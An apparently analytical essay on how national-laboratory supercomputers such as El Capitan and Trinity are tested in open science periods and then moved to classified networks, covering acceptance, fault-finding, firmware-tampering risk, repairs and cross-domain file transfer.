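Tuolumne fills nine cabinets. If LLNL had added them to El Capitan instead, the classified machine would have been 10% larger. A calculation that took 30 days on all of El Capitan would then have taken about 27, assuming it made perfect use of the extra nodes.

The loss to the weapons programme is real, but this is an upper limit on it, because M&IC and the biology programme share Tuolumne and presumably its cost. They would have had little reason to pay for nodes that their users could not reach. The twin's separate login nodes and storage do add a little to its cost.

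The twin's cost has to be weighed against its benefit to the classified work. If it helped programmers make their codes 10% faster, it would roughly pay for itself even if ASC had bought all of it. Improvements of that size are plausible. Draeger reported that better memory management had halved the GPU memory that MARBL needed for one test problem. But that problem ran on only a few nodes, so the result supports having an open machine of the right design but doesn't show that it needs 1,152 nodes.

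If testing were the only purpose, something like RZAdams would probably be enough. It has 128 nodes in a single cabinet, about 1% of El Capitan. It can reproduce compiler bugs, faults within a node and many of the simpler network problems. A twin the size of Tuolumne, with eight more cabinets, would also allow valuable tests on several hundred nodes, but these would still miss the faults that appear at 8,000 nodes. A buyer with no outside users could reasonably spend most of the money for those extra cabinets on the main machine instead, and test it thoroughly before closing it off.

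Tuolumne is the main machine for LLNL's many outside users. Its size seems to reflect how much open science the laboratory and its partners wanted to pay for, with better testing as a substantial added benefit.

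## Acceptance, fault-finding and science in the open months

El Capitan's compute blades, the trays that hold its nodes, arrived at Livermore between March and May 2024, and HPE's staff installed them. The laboratory's administrators got access in June, and the first users followed on the Collaboration Zone. Livermore accepted the machine from HPE in October, after the tests the contract required. Users kept running open jobs until the middle of March 2025, when the laboratory moved the machine to the SCF. LeGendre and Bertsch give these dates, which mean laboratory staff had about nine months with El Capitan on an open network, four before acceptance and five after.

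Trinity, which Los Alamos and Sandia bought together, went through the process twice because Cray delivered it in halves. The first half had conventional Intel processors, and the second had Intel's Knights Landing, a new design with 68 cores per chip. insideHPC's *LANL Adds Capacity to Trinity Supercomputer for Stockpile Stewardship* gives the dates of both open campaigns. The first half was already doing classified work when the second campaign began, and Los Alamos joined the halves in the summer of 2017.

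| Machine | Accepted | Open science | Classified work began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, first half | December 2015 | 12 February to 8 April 2016 | July 2016 |
| Trinity, second half | December 2016 | February to May 2017 | July 2017 |
| El Capitan | October 2024 | Until mid-March 2025 | March 2025 |

Sequoia took longer, arriving at Livermore in early 2012 and completing its move to classified work in April 2013 (Johnston, 2013, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*).

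### What El Capitan had to pass

ASC set a formal milestone for El Capitan's readiness to join the classified environment. It had these technical requirements:

- HPE had delivered all the hardware and substantially finished installing it.
- The basic system software worked.
- HPE had completed its benchmarks and application tests on site.
- Livermore had written plans for user support and access, and shared them with Los Alamos and Sandia.
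- At least three unclassified ASC codes had run on the machine.
- Staff could start integrating the machine with the laboratory's other systems.

The three laboratories also had to review the results together.

The three codes were Ares, MARBL and Miranda, according to LeGendre and Bertsch. Ares simulated a Rayleigh-Taylor instability, the fingers that form when a light fluid pushes on a heavy one, in material converging on a centre. The calculation divided space into 97.5 billion zones. Its throughput on 2,048 nodes of El Capitan was four times that on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, or about eight times as much per node. MARBL, also on 2,048 nodes, simulated a shock-driven Kelvin-Helmholtz instability, the ripples that appear where two fluids slide past each other. Miranda ran a high-resolution wind tunnel simulation on 4,096 nodes.

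The milestone set a fairly low bar for the codes, with no minimum number of nodes, speed or period without failures. The largest of the three runs used 37% of the machine. LeGendre and Bertsch compare speeds only for Ares, so the other two examples show that the codes ran but not how well. They wrote their summary in July 2025, four months after the move, and the milestone wasn't due until the end of September. The summary therefore recorded El Capitan's readiness after the fact and can't have determined when the machine moved.

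The acceptance tests were broader. They included 13 named benchmarks, among them a cosmology code, a climate model and a neural network, plus a series of small tests of memory, compilers and communication. One benchmark was Quicksilver, a *proxy application*, or short program that imitates a much larger one. *Trinity*, an early account of that machine by Hemmert, Rajan and colleagues, describes Quicksilver as a program of about 7,000 lines that follows particles through materials in much the same way as a larger Livermore code. Its data on how particles interact with matter is synthetic, so Livermore can give the program to anyone. A manufacturer can therefore tune its hardware for this kind of weapons work without seeing any of that work. But a short program can't reproduce exactly how a large one uses memory, so a change that speeds up Quicksilver may not help the real code.

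Trinity's contract set a target for application performance. For each of three codes, staff multiplied the increase in the size or complexity of the problem by the increase in speed, both relative to an older machine called Cielo. A problem eight times as large that ran 1.2 times as fast would score 9.6. The first half of Trinity needed an average of 4 and scored 14.5, mostly because Qbox, a materials code, scored 34.7. The other two, Nalu and PARTISN, scored 4.0 and 4.8. An average like this can be high even if one code barely improved, so a buyer who cares about every code should set a minimum for each.

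Linpack, a widely reported test, measures how fast a machine solves a very large set of equations. Sierra reached 94.6 petaflops on it in 2018, about three-quarters of its peak, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sierra Supercomputer Dedicated and Ranked*. A long Linpack run across most of a machine is a good check that the parts work together, but the test's calculations are much more regular than those of a physics code.

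### Faults that acceptance missed

Trinity's second half had passed its acceptance tests by the end of 2016, averaging 9.4 on the application measure against a required 8, but it still had serious faults. Stan Moore's team at Sandia found some of them in the following months while using LAMMPS, a program that simulates materials as collections of atoms or larger particles. Moore, Wood and Thompson counted 23 times when a node had an unrecoverable hardware error and needed a restart in *LAMMPS Project Report for the Trinity KNL Open Science Period*. The team gave Cray and Intel an input file that reproduced the problem, but the companies had not found the cause when the report came out.

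They also found a node that did arithmetic incorrectly. This is worse than a node that stops, because a program can keep running and produce a wrong answer. Smaller errors might have ended up in someone's results, but these made simulations crash, which led the team to the node. Trinity's staff then removed it.

Livermore's Mercury team, an earlier open user, had come across a mistake in Trinity's setup while testing software that saves checkpoints to a *RAM disk*, a part of a node's memory that programs can use like a fast disk. The software kept aborting on some nodes. When the team reported this, Los Alamos discovered that the scripts that wipe the RAM disks between jobs had been installed on Trinitite, a small test system, but not on Trinity. *LLNL Mercury Project Trinity Open Science Final Report* (Brantley, Dawson and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a technical nuisance, which it was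 at the time. On a classified machine, the same omission might have left one project's data where the next project's job could read it.

Although neither of these teams was there to test the hardware, both ran large calculations whose results they understood well, and both had a reason to investigate anything that looked wrong. Jim Lujan, Trinity's project director, told insideHPC that the main benefit of open science was finding the remaining hardware and software problems, and he mentioned the scientific results second. Johnston likewise reports that early unclassified work on Sequoia let NNSA's researchers and IBM's computer scientists fix bugs before the machine moved.

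On El Capitan, much of the effort went into software that copes with faults. The developers of Flux, the job scheduler, had never run it on such a large system. They extended it to detect failing hardware and stop sending new jobs there, and tested it with very large jobs and very large numbers of jobs. Livermore also wrote compiler wrappers, small programs that correct common user mistakes and work around known bugs. Users could bypass these and call HPE's tools directly, which helped when they wanted to show HPE a bug in its own software.

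### Sending logs to the manufacturer

Most of these faults could also have been found on a classified network, but fixing them there would have taken longer, because the people who understand a new machine best mostly work for its suppliers.

Los Alamos and Sandia wanted to replace Trinity's job scheduler, Moab, with Slurm, partly so that all three weapons laboratories would use the same one. They had little experience of Slurm on a machine like Trinity, so they tried it first on the half that was still in the open. *Trinity*, a later paper with the same short title by Hemmert, Moore and colleagues, explains that on this half they "could easily send logs and diagnose issues more rapidly" with Cray and SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm.

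Scientists were using that half at the time and needed Moab, so the staff set up the machine to boot with either scheduler. During an eight-hour maintenance window, they restarted it with Slurm, ran full-scale tests, changed the settings and tested again. Then they restarted it with Moab and returned it to the scientists. Hemmert, Davis and colleagues (2018) estimate in their slides that this saved about a week of downtime when the laboratories later switched permanently.

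Sandia's work on Dark Storm, the version of Red Storm for other security agencies, shows how fast such exchanges can be. The new external storage needed several months of testing, with help from Cray and the company behind Lustre, the storage's file system. A test could produce tens of gigabytes of logs, which Sandia sent overnight from New Mexico to analysts in Europe. The analysts studied them early the next day and had suggestions ready when staff in the western United States came to work. Noe and colleagues say the teams repeated this cycle until the system passed.

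At one round a day, a fault that needs six rounds of this kind would take about a week to solve. If the logs came from a classified machine and a reviewer needed three days to clear each set for release, the same fault would take more than three weeks, and the review might remove the detail the analyst needed. Hemmert, Rajan and colleagues expected Trinity to produce about 4 terabytes of log and performance data a day, far more than a reviewer could read line by line. They warned that debugging the machine's new storage would become "a serious effort" on the classified network.

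An open network helps even before the machine arrives. In June 2015, administrators at Los Alamos and Sandia received a test version of Cray's rewritten system software and installed it on a small development system. They reported bugs and design problems directly to Cray's developers, whose own tests ran under controlled conditions and did not always match what a customer would do. The software for managing Trinity's login nodes didn't meet the Department of Energy's security standards by default, and the administrators and Cray worked on that together.

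However, Livermore's policy for this type of open network did not let the Mercury team include debugging symbols in its program. These labels connect the machine's instructions to the source code, and presumably they would have revealed too much about how Mercury works. Without them, the team could not track down several errors in its own code. One of its largest calculations failed with an internal error that the team had not solved when the open period ended. Faults in a sensitive program, as opposed to faults in the machine, may be easier to investigate on the classified network.

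Trinity's second half was in a separate network enclave with its own file system and switches, as DeConinck, Nam and colleagues describe in *Runtime collection and analysis of system metrics for production monitoring of Trinity*. The only connections to the wider laboratory network were those staff needed for logins, file transfers and administration. This let staff reconfigure or break the new machine without disturbing the others. It also limited how much monitoring data they could send to the laboratory's main monitoring system, though basic system logs still went there.

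### Results from Trinity

The Mercury team used Trinity's first campaign to check whether its usual calculations followed enough particles. Mercury simulates radiation passing through a city by following many random particles, and using more of them should give a more precise answer but take more computing. The team usually used a billion. It repeated the calculations with 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion, and the usual results agreed with the largest ones to within one standard deviation. A billion particles therefore seem to be enough for future calculations of this kind. The statistical error shrank more slowly than the team expected, and the team could not yet explain why.

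The team ran 385 jobs and used 20.6 million processor-hours, equal to nearly three days on the whole of that half. Most of the work needed far less than a whole machine. The 16-billion-particle runs each used 18,432 cores, or 576 of the 9,436 nodes. The team learned more about the machine by testing how Mercury performed on increasing numbers of cores. The code lost at most 8% of its efficiency between 1,152 and 18,432 cores, then became about three times slower at 36,864. The open period ended before anyone could investigate the slowdown.

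Eight teams took part in the second campaign, and two of them entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for high-performance computing. One entry was a LAMMPS simulation of a shock wave in the explosive RDX. Real explosives consist of many small crystals, and the boundaries between them affect whether an accidental knock sets off a detonation. To model a piece big enough to contain such crystals, the team and its partners at the US Army Research Laboratory treated each molecule of 21 atoms as a single particle. The largest simulation had 1.1 billion particles, representing nearly 24 billion atoms, and ran on up to 8,820 of the 9,984 nodes.

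That run needed two sessions with the whole machine to itself. In the first, the two smaller versions finished, but the largest ran out of memory and its checkpoint file was corrupt. The team fixed both problems and completed everything in the second session, though failing nodes forced several restarts. The entry did not reach the final of the prize, but the run tested Trinity severely and would have been difficult to arrange once weapons work was waiting for the machine.

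The team also simulated another explosive, HNS, atom by atom to see how tiny holes in the material collapse under a shock and start a reaction. According to Moore and colleagues, the mechanisms they found are now part of CTH, Sandia's code for modelling strong shocks. So some of the open science improved a tool the laboratories use in their own work.

Other groups studied the machine itself. DeConinck and colleagues tested whether their monitoring software, which read hundreds of measurements from every node once a second, slowed down the programs running there. They used the entire second half of Trinity to run two mixtures of large jobs, each twice with monitoring and twice without, and found no significant slowdown. However, one copy of CTH took much longer than the other, identical copies, which suggested either that some parts of the machine were slower than others or that neighbouring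 jobs were interfering with it.

Sandia's researchers also collected the scheduler's records of every job that users ran during the second campaign. In *Open science on Trinity's knights landing partition*, Levy, Bays and Ferreira analysed how people requested time and nodes, to help people design scheduling software. Data from such a large machine is valuable to outside researchers, and the open period is the natural time to gather it because the same records from a classified machine might identify sensitive programs and the people running them. But the data is a limited guide to classified scheduling, since a few selected teams with a deadline probably don't use a machine the way weapons designers do.

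### Results from Sequoia

Sequoia was the first computer with more than a million cores. Livermore's researchers used all 1,572,864 of them to simulate powerful lasers striking dense plasma, a step in one proposed method of producing fusion energy. Their program tracked the charged particles and the electromagnetic forces between them. Johnston calls this simulation the largest of its type by number of cores. Other Livermore scientists modelled how small amounts of heavier elements affect burning hydrogen plasma, which matters for designing fuel capsules at the laboratory's laser fusion facility. Los Alamos ran turbulence simulations, and Sandia studied the metal tantalum.

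Johnston's article is a laboratory press release that covers the size of these runs in much more detail than their findings. It is good evidence that several very different programs could run at extreme scale on the machine.

Sequoia also ran Cardioid, which Livermore and IBM had written together to simulate the electrical signals in a human heart. When Sequoia moved, Cardioid's development continued on Vulcan, the open twin. A twin lets a project that starts during the open months continue afterwards, even if it has to shrink.

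### Problems that remained after the move

Teams can test only what is ready in time for the open months. Trinity had a new kind of fast storage, the burst buffer, between its memory and its disks. The Mercury team had planned to adapt its checkpoint software to the burst buffer in several stages, but the first working version arrived too late for the team to finish. Brantley and colleagues had hoped to measure its speed but collected no data. Much of the delay came from moving between test systems, because features that worked on Trinitite often needed debugging again on the next system and then on Trinity.

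In the spring of 2016, after the first open campaign, Trinity's administrators still had trouble starting the whole machine reliably and recovering the burst buffer when it failed. They had done much of their burst buffer testing on a small system and worried that they had too little experience with it at full scale. Trinity's first half began classified work that July, so they had at most a few months left to work on these problems during the open period. A fixed end date for the open period is risky when an important component is late.

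The full Trinity also existed only after the laboratories had joined its halves on the classified network, so nobody could have tested it in the open. In March 2018 a Sandia team ran SPARTA, a program that simulates gases molecule by molecule, on more than 19,000 of its nodes. Moore and Gallis (2018), in *Full Trinity run with SPARTA*, report that six hardware failures, three of them node failures, stopped the calculation. Twice the team tried to restart and found the checkpoint files corrupt. At first the program ran at less than a twentieth of its proper speed because two slow nodes held up all the others.

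A year earlier, Moore had reported the 23 node failures during the open period, and he and Gallis cite them as a sign that Trinity was prone to such failures. The open months had exposed the weakness and given Cray and Intel a way to reproduce it, but Moore and Gallis still did not know the cause.

The SPARTA run also exposed a bug in the program. When it read its checkpoint at full scale, a number became too large for the space the code allowed for it. This had not happened when SPARTA ran on all of Sequoia, so a successful run on an entire earlier machine does not prove that a code will work on all of the next one.

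Some performance problems appear only with the calculations that weapons designers care about. After Trinity entered the secure environment, specialists from Cray worked with Los Alamos's programmers on xRAGE, a code for radiation and fluid flow. They found that it spent too long working out which parts of the calculation needed to exchange data. A new method made the whole code about three times as fast at large scale, which helped far more than most hardware repairs do. A laboratory that relied on the open months alone would have missed this improvement, because it depended on the manufacturer's staff being able to work with the code's developers after the move.

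### Whether the open science is worth the wait

El Capitan spent about five months in the open after acceptance, or 4% of a ten-year life. The loss is a little greater than that share suggests, because a supercomputer is most valuable when it is new and nothing else can match it. An urgent question about a weapon might also arise during those months.

Several things reduce the disruption to the weapons programme. Sierra served classified users until September 2025, so the programme still had a large machine while it waited. Trinity's first half did classified work while its second half was open. Some of the open months also went to finding early faults, which would have been necessary anyway. If ten weeks of debugging in the open would have taken twenty on the classified network, an open period of twenty weeks would not have delayed the weapons programme.

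The scientific results are a weaker justification for the open months. Some work, such as the RDX simulation, needed nearly a whole machine for a short time. But the Mercury team's study of particle numbers fitted on 6% of its half of Trinity, and a project like that could run on an open twin or a civilian supercomputer, so it is hard to argue that NNSA should keep weapons designers waiting for it. Research on explosives, fusion and metals under pressure is a stronger reason because it is closer to the laboratories' mission, though much of it could also continue after the move, using whatever machine time the classified users could spare.

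The case for open science is much stronger if it is a form of testing. Scientists found the node with the bad arithmetic and the missing wiping scripts, which benchmarks had not caught, because they brought unfamiliar programs and checked the answers. A laboratory could hire people to run artificial jobs for three months, but they would probably find fewer faults and would produce nothing else of value.

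This suggests choosing teams by how hard their work will push the machine, and giving several of them sessions on the whole machine. The right length for the open period is harder to judge from the record. Past periods have ranged from two months for Trinity's first half, which was too short for the burst buffer, to about a year for Venado, a Los Alamos machine for AI. A sensible rule would be to keep the machine open until its main components have all run under heavy load and new faults have become rare, then move it even if some of the scientists have not finished.

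## Moving the machine to the classified network

El Capitan ran its last open jobs on 16 March 2025, and Livermore began moving it to the SCF the next day. Senior officials had told journalists on a press tour three months earlier that the move would happen in mid-March (Salem 2024, *Wrap up*).

Livermore's staff call the move a "swing", and it was mainly a change of network. They almost certainly left the cabinets where they were, since LeGendre and Bertsch report that the machine had joined the classified environment before the end of March. Four days before the move, England and colleagues gave users the plan:

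1. From 17 March, staff would move the machine to the SCF. One file system, Lustre4, would start empty.
2. "Friendly Early Users" would check that the machine still worked.
3. Teams competing for the Gordon Bell Prize would finish their work before the deadline of 15 April.
4. Programmers from all three weapons laboratories would bring their codes over and check the results.
5. Work on the system would continue, some of it by the vendor. Users in the current six-month campaign could explore the machine, with "no promises on production cycles".
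6. Production would start in September, with the next campaign.

The laboratory seems to have kept roughly to this plan. Early users were running classified work by July, and Gonsiorowski lists El Capitan in the new campaign in mid-October.

The warning about Lustre4 read "no data preserved, plan accordingly", so anyone who wanted to keep their files had to copy them elsewhere before the move. Security rules did not require an empty file system, because unclassified files may go onto a classified network. The reasons were probably practical. Many of the files belonged to people who could never have an account on the SCF, and an empty file system can't contain a harmful program that one of them left behind. England and colleagues don't say whether staff erased the old disks or connected different ones.

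The fourth step was necessary because the codes tested during the open months were all unclassified. Tenaya, Livermore's early-access machine on the classified side, used processors from the generation before El Capitan's MI300A, so many classified codes had probably never run on the MI300A. Programmers had to build these codes on El Capitan and compare their results with those from older machines.

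### Prize entries on both sides of the move

Two teams used almost all of El Capitan for work that reached the final of the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize. One team used the machine only before it moved to the classified network, while the other did part of its work after the move.

The first team worked on tsunami warnings. At a conference in November 2024, its lead author, Stefan Henneking of the University of Texas, ran into a Livermore mathematician who suggested using El Capitan while it was still open. *Tsunami Forecasting Goes Exascale* (2026), in the laboratory's magazine S&TR, dates the team's largest run to the early hours of 2 March 2025, 15 days before the move. The run had 55.5 trillion unknowns and used 43,520 processors, about 98% of the machine. The team made the results public that April in *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale* (Henneking, Camier and colleagues, 2025) and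 later won the prize.

The second team, led by Georgia Tech, simulated the exhaust of a rocket with 33 engines on all 11,136 nodes. According to LLNL's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* (2025), the team did only part of the work before the move, and laboratory and HPE staff helped it "use the machine on the classified network". So some of the work seems to have run after 17 March, as the plan allowed. The laboratory supported the simulation mainly as a test of the machine, and most of the effort went into faults that appeared only at full scale, which staff were still finding around the time of the move.

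LLNL doesn't explain how a university team worked on a network that requires a Q clearance. The simplest explanation is that cleared staff ran the program for the team. The program is open source, so bringing it onto the network would have been easy.

Getting the results out would have been harder, but a prize entry depends mostly on running times, energy use and a few images. A reviewer can read a page of such figures and confirm that they describe rocket exhaust. Nobody could inspect the full output, because the simulation had more than 100 trillion grid points with five values at each, or at least a petabyte of data even at two bytes per value. The team also ran the problem on Frontier, an unclassified machine at Oak Ridge, where it could keep detailed output without a classification review.

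The El Capitan results may also have taken longer to reach the public. In May 2025, *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the rocket paper, reported full-machine tests on Frontier and on Alps, a Swiss machine. The abstract didn't mention El Capitan. That omission would fit a slow review, though the team may have made the El Capitan runs later.

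A project that needs to copy large amounts of data off the machine has more reason to finish before the move. The tsunami method calculates in advance how the ocean would respond to movements of the sea floor, so a small computer can produce a forecast in 0.2 seconds during an earthquake. If the only copy of those calculations were on a classified machine, a warning centre couldn't use the method until someone approved the data for release.

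### Joining the halves of Trinity

Trinity's staff published a much fuller account of their move. They took the machine's classified half and its still-open half offline on 1 June 2017 and returned them to users on 6 July as a single classified machine.

According to Hemmert and colleagues, staff changed the cables, reconfigured the system and started it up. They tested the main subsystems, then the speed of real applications, and finished with a short reliability test.

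The recabling joined the internal networks of the two halves into the largest network of its type that Cray had ever installed. Each half also had its own management system, the computers from which administrators start, configure and monitor everything else. Staff disconnected the one that had run the open half and used the other to run the whole machine. Hemmert and colleagues don't give a security reason for this, but it was safer than running a classified machine from a management system that had spent months on an open network.

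The schedule was tight because the weapons programme wanted the machine back. Staff had most of the configuration changes ready before the hardware teams finished moving cables. Their fallback plans were to run the two halves as separate machines or return to the old job scheduler (Hemmert, Davis and colleagues, 2018).

However, staff joined the halves, replaced the scheduler and turned on "hugepages", a setting that manages memory in larger blocks, for all users at the same time. Afterwards, a large program repeatedly crashed at about 8,000 nodes, and staff had to restart every node it had been using. The operating system did not count the larger blocks properly, so a program could take more memory than a node had. The new scheduler did not pass on the error messages that would have made this obvious, and staff found the cause only shortly before their paper came out in 2018.

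In the meantime they limited jobs to about 2,000 nodes, roughly a tenth of the machine. They also set this limit because of other problems that arose at large scale. For example, changing the operating mode of many Knights Landing processors at once disrupted the whole network, so staff let users do it on only 100 nodes.

The open half had 9,984 nodes, so staff might have found the memory fault before the move if they had turned on the new setting there and run a large enough job. It is better to settle the configuration while a machine is still in the open, test it at full size, and change as little as possible during the move. This was not entirely possible with Trinity. Its main file systems had arrived with the first half, but staff could not test them fully until the merger connected another 108 of the nodes that carry data to them.

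The merger also left users of the first half without their machine for five weeks, after they had been doing classified work for almost a year.

### How long the moves took

InsideHPC gives the dates of Trinity's open periods. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives approximate dates for Sierra, counted from the machine's first startup. Johnston gives only the season when Sequoia arrived, and R&D World published the announcement that Sequoia's move was complete.

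| Machine | Open use | Out of service for the move | Limited classified use |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | June 2024 to 16 March 2025 | From 17 March; on the classified network within two weeks | Spring 2025 to September 2025 (planned) |
| Trinity, first half | 12 February to 8 April 2016 | At most 88 days, to 5 July 2016 | No published dates |
| Trinity, second half | 8 February to 31 May 2017 | 35 days, to 6 July 2017 | From 6 July 2017, with smaller jobs; no published end |
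| Sierra | About 1 March 2018 to about 20 January 2019 | No published dates | No published dates |
| Sequoia | From early 2012 | Complete by 17 April 2013 | No published dates |

Moving Trinity's first half to the classified network took at most 88 days. That is the time between the end of open science and the first classified campaign, and staff or early users may have been using the machine for much of it.

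Changing El Capitan's network took days, but production was planned to start at least five and a half months after the move began, a gap longer than the open period after acceptance. Scheduling may explain some of that wait, since a machine that isn't ready when one campaign begins may have to wait for the next. Anyone planning a similar move should therefore count the time until normal work resumes, as well as the days when the machine is switched off.

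These months were useful because early users could run classified codes and find problems. But the schedule left little room for delay. Livermore shut down Sierra on 30 September, so the two machines overlapped in production by a month at most.

### Whether a compromise could cross with the machine

The main security objection to an open period is that someone might alter the machine's software or firmware in a way that survives the move. While El Capitan was open, an outside researcher, one of the manufacturer's staff or somebody using a stolen account might have done this. An ordinary user would first have had to get past the account's restrictions, but engineers who install and repair the hardware start with much more access.

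An empty file system removes only part of this danger, because erasing files doesn't change firmware. A supercomputer has firmware on its circuit boards, network cards and storage drives, and in the small controllers that switch nodes on and off. In 2015 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a hacking group that could rewrite hard drive firmware. Its changes survived reformatting the drive and reinstalling the operating system.

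Once the machine is behind the air gap, altered firmware can't simply send secrets back to whoever wrote it. It could still damage the machine or spoil its results without an outside connection. Users found the Trinity node with the bad arithmetic because it crashed their simulations, but an attacker would aim for errors too small to cause a crash. Altered firmware could also hide data in a component that later leaves the building, which is one reason to control failed parts strictly.

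US government guidance covers these threats in general terms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of protections, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). For the most sensitive systems, NIST recommends a set of these protections, including tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and firmware, and inspections of hardware for tampering. The committee that sets security rules for classified federal systems draws its requirements from the same catalogue. Agencies still have a lot of discretion over which components to check and how often, and they decide this during a system's formal security approval.

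NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018) is more specific. It recommends, largely to manufacturers, that a device accept only updates with a valid digital signature, detect firmware that has changed, and be able to restore a good copy. Neither document sets out a procedure for a supercomputer that has spent months in open use.

The recommended checks also have limits. A signature shows who issued the firmware but doesn't prove that it is harmless, so it offers no protection against an attacker inside the manufacturer. A compromised device may also report a false firmware version. Reading the memory chip directly is more reliable, but slow on a machine of El Capitan's size. If an attacker had altered 1% of its 11,136 nodes, staff who inspected 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered node. If the attacker had altered only one node, the chance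 would be under 3%. Restoring the firmware on every node is therefore a better defence than sampling, provided the restoration can be trusted.

The laboratories disclose very little about what they do. The readiness requirements that LeGendre and Bertsch list for El Capitan don't mention firmware or checks for tampering. The steps that Hemmert and colleagues describe for Trinity tested whether the machine worked and how fast and reliable it was. These omissions are weak evidence that nobody checked for tampering, because both accounts were written for users and other computing centres, and a laboratory has good reason not to publish the details of its defences.

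Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public accounts whether staff reinstall all the firmware before a move, or where staff get their trusted copies. They also can't tell whether staff replace the management computers, which would be the most valuable target, or whether any check has ever found anything.

An open period adds to a risk the laboratory would face anyway. A machine installed directly on the classified network would contain the same chips and firmware from the same suppliers, and would need their updates for years. Direct installation would keep out the outside users and anyone who had stolen their passwords, but a dishonest supplier would still have a way in. Los Alamos reduced the added risk by giving the second half of Trinity its own network enclave with few connections.

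The move needed care because adding hardware to a machine that already holds secrets is riskier than moving a whole new machine. Trinity's second half joined the same internal network as nodes that had been running weapons calculations for almost a year. El Capitan had no existing classified half, so staff could in principle check all of it before it held any secrets, although it then shared a network with other classified systems.

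The objection justifies treating everything writable in the machine as suspect, and restoring or replacing it before the move. That would take time, but much of the same work would be sensible for a machine straight from the factory. The objection doesn't seem a good enough reason to give up the open period, given how many faults outside users and the manufacturer's engineers find during it.

### Repairs after the move

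Repairs become harder once the machine holds classified data. When a disk fails on an open machine, the customer can normally return it to the manufacturer for a replacement. On a classified machine such as Red Storm, staff have to destroy the disk because it may still hold readable data, and they can't reliably erase a disk that no longer responds to commands. Destroying it also prevents data from leaving on a working disk that altered firmware has falsely reported as failed.

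Replacing the destroyed disks costs little. If a machine had 5,000 drives and 1% failed each year, the laboratory would destroy 50 a year. The bigger problem may be that the manufacturer can't examine the failed drives, so a defect that affects a whole batch could take longer to understand. The same applies to flash storage, such as that in El Capitan's Rabbits.

The requirements Tomkins and Camp set out for Red Storm called for enough spare parts on site to cover every failure that could reasonably be expected. Support staff had to be present from seven in the morning to seven in the evening on working days, and to respond within two hours at other times. These terms applied to the whole machine, but they mattered more on the classified side, where the company's engineers couldn't log in from their offices to look at a fault.

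Uncleared engineers can sometimes work on a classified machine, but only under restrictions. For the most sensitive systems, NIST recommends in its catalogue that a cleared person with the right technical knowledge escort and supervise them. Before they start, staff should clear the working memory and remove or disconnect any storage that keeps its contents without power. On a supercomputer, this would mean stopping the affected section and disconnecting its storage, which could make it hard to diagnose a fault that appears only when a large job is running.

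The move is much easier if the manufacturer has cleared staff at the site. HPE presumably had some at Livermore, since it helped with the rocket simulation on the classified network and the plan for El Capitan included vendor work after the move. A Q clearance can take many months, so the manufacturer has to choose these people well before the machine leaves the open network.

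## Working across the gap after the move

After El Capitan moved to the SCF, programmers could still write code on Tuolumne, but they could no longer try it on El Capitan from the same network. Suppose a programmer at Livermore finds a way to make an unclassified physics code use less memory. Weapons designers want the new version on El Capitan, so she has to get it across the gap and, if it fails there, find out why.

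### Sending a code change up

She writes the change on Tuolumne and stores it in GitLab, software that keeps every version of a code and can test new ones automatically. *An introduction to developing GitLab/Jacamar runner analyst centric workflows at Sandia* (Robinson, Swan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the testing works. When a programmer submits a change, GitLab passes a list of instructions to a "runner", a small program on the supercomputer. The runner copies the code, builds it and tests it under the programmer's account, so it has no more access than she does. A colleague then reads the change and approves it.

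She sends the code up through the file interchange service, for which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory publishes instructions. She packs the code into a single archive because the service can't handle directories. The archive also keeps the names of the files inside unchanged, since the service replaces every hyphen and space in a file name with an underscore. She copies the archive to a folder called TO on an unclassified server, and it normally appears 10 to 15 minutes later in a folder called FROM on a classified one.

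The archive crosses an electronic link, often called a data diode, that carries data only upward. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022) lists such links as one way to move data between networks with different security levels, along with "sneakernet" (carrying it by hand). The SCF therefore does have one connection to the open networks, but an intruder on the SCF couldn't use it to send anything out. The link can't carry a receipt back either, which is probably why the service doesn't tell users that their files have arrived. The laboratory makes each user responsible for keeping viruses out of the files.

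On the classified side, she rebuilds the code with El Capitan's own compilers and libraries. The build may need third-party source code that would normally come from the internet, so someone has to bring that over too. LANL's *Spack Deployments* describes a tool that collects this code in advance for isolated machines. Sandia has also used containers, which package a program with most of the software it needs. Warren (2018) reported in *Containers on Production HPC Systems* that staff built most containers on unclassified networks and moved them to the classified side by automated transfer. Containers of 5 to 10 gigabytes were ideal, and users had to compete for the transfer service, but Warren concluded that containers "will fully work" with it.

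Before anyone uses classified data, it makes sense to repeat a test that passed on Tuolumne on the classified machine. If the answers differ, the cause is probably in the machine or its software. Once they match, a designer can run the code with the shape and materials of a real weapon.

### Bringing an error log down

If that run crashes, the error log might show HPE's engineers or the programmer's uncleared colleagues what went wrong. But most SCF users can't send any file down. The laboratory's instructions set very different rules for the two directions:

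| | Up to the SCF | Down to the open networks |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send files | Anyone with an account for the service | Only users with a stated need |
| Who must sign | Computer coordinator | Computer coordinator, and a division leader or department head |
| How long permission lasts | No expiry | One year, then renewal |
| What may cross | Any file | Text; images and films by a special process |
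| Classification review | None | Two reviewers |
| Method | One-way link, or tape for very large transfers | Tape |
| Usual time | 10–15 minutes by link, 4 hours by tape | 1–2 hours after the review |

The reviewers are *derivative classifiers*, employees authorized to decide whether a document contains classified information. Each pool of classifiers serves one group of users, and everyone in it must be able to understand those users' files. Under LLNL's instructions for classifiers, the user tells a classifier that a file is waiting. The classifier moves the file to an area where the user can't alter it, copies it to another classified machine and reads it there. A second classifier must agree that it is unclassified. If they reject the file, the software deletes it and overwrites the space it occupied.

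The computing centre expects an administrator who knows the system to be the first to classify system data, such as a log from the machine. A log meant for HPE would also need another review. LLNL's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), the access request form, warns users that material needs separate checks before it leaves the laboratory.

A file sent up to the classified network might carry a virus, which could do serious damage, but staff would have some chance of containing it. A secret sent down to the unclassified network would be on a system that outsiders use, and the laboratory couldn't be sure of getting it back. Software can search a log for forbidden words, but whether a temperature or a file name is secret depends on what it refers to, so someone who knows the subject has to read the log.

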